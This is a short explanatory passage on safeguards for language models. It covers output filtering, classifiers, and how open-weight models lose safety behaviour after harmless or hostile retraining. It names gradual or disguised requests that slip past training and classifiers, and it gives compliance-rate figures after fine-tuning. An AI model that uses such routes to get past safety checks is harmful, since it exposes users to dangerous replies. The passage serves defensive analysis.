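Filtering could help more in long conversations, where a disguised or gradual request might get past both the model's training and the classifiers. But nobody has published a measurement of how many harmful replies filtering would prevent in a product that already has the other safeguards.

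The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards outside the weights. Li, Tang and colleagues' safety reflections remained effective while the model's owner could add some safety examples to any retraining and control the format of the conversation. Without those two safeguards, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless retraining and from 7% to 79.5% after hostile retraining.

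Deleting a reserved part of the model before release would, like filtering, affect every copy. The benefits of good examples may also last, since Tice and colleagues found that they survived further training on harmless material. These options therefore matter most when a company builds an app on an open-weight model and adds no safeguards of its own, although adding a classifier and a crisis-line button would be fairly cheap.
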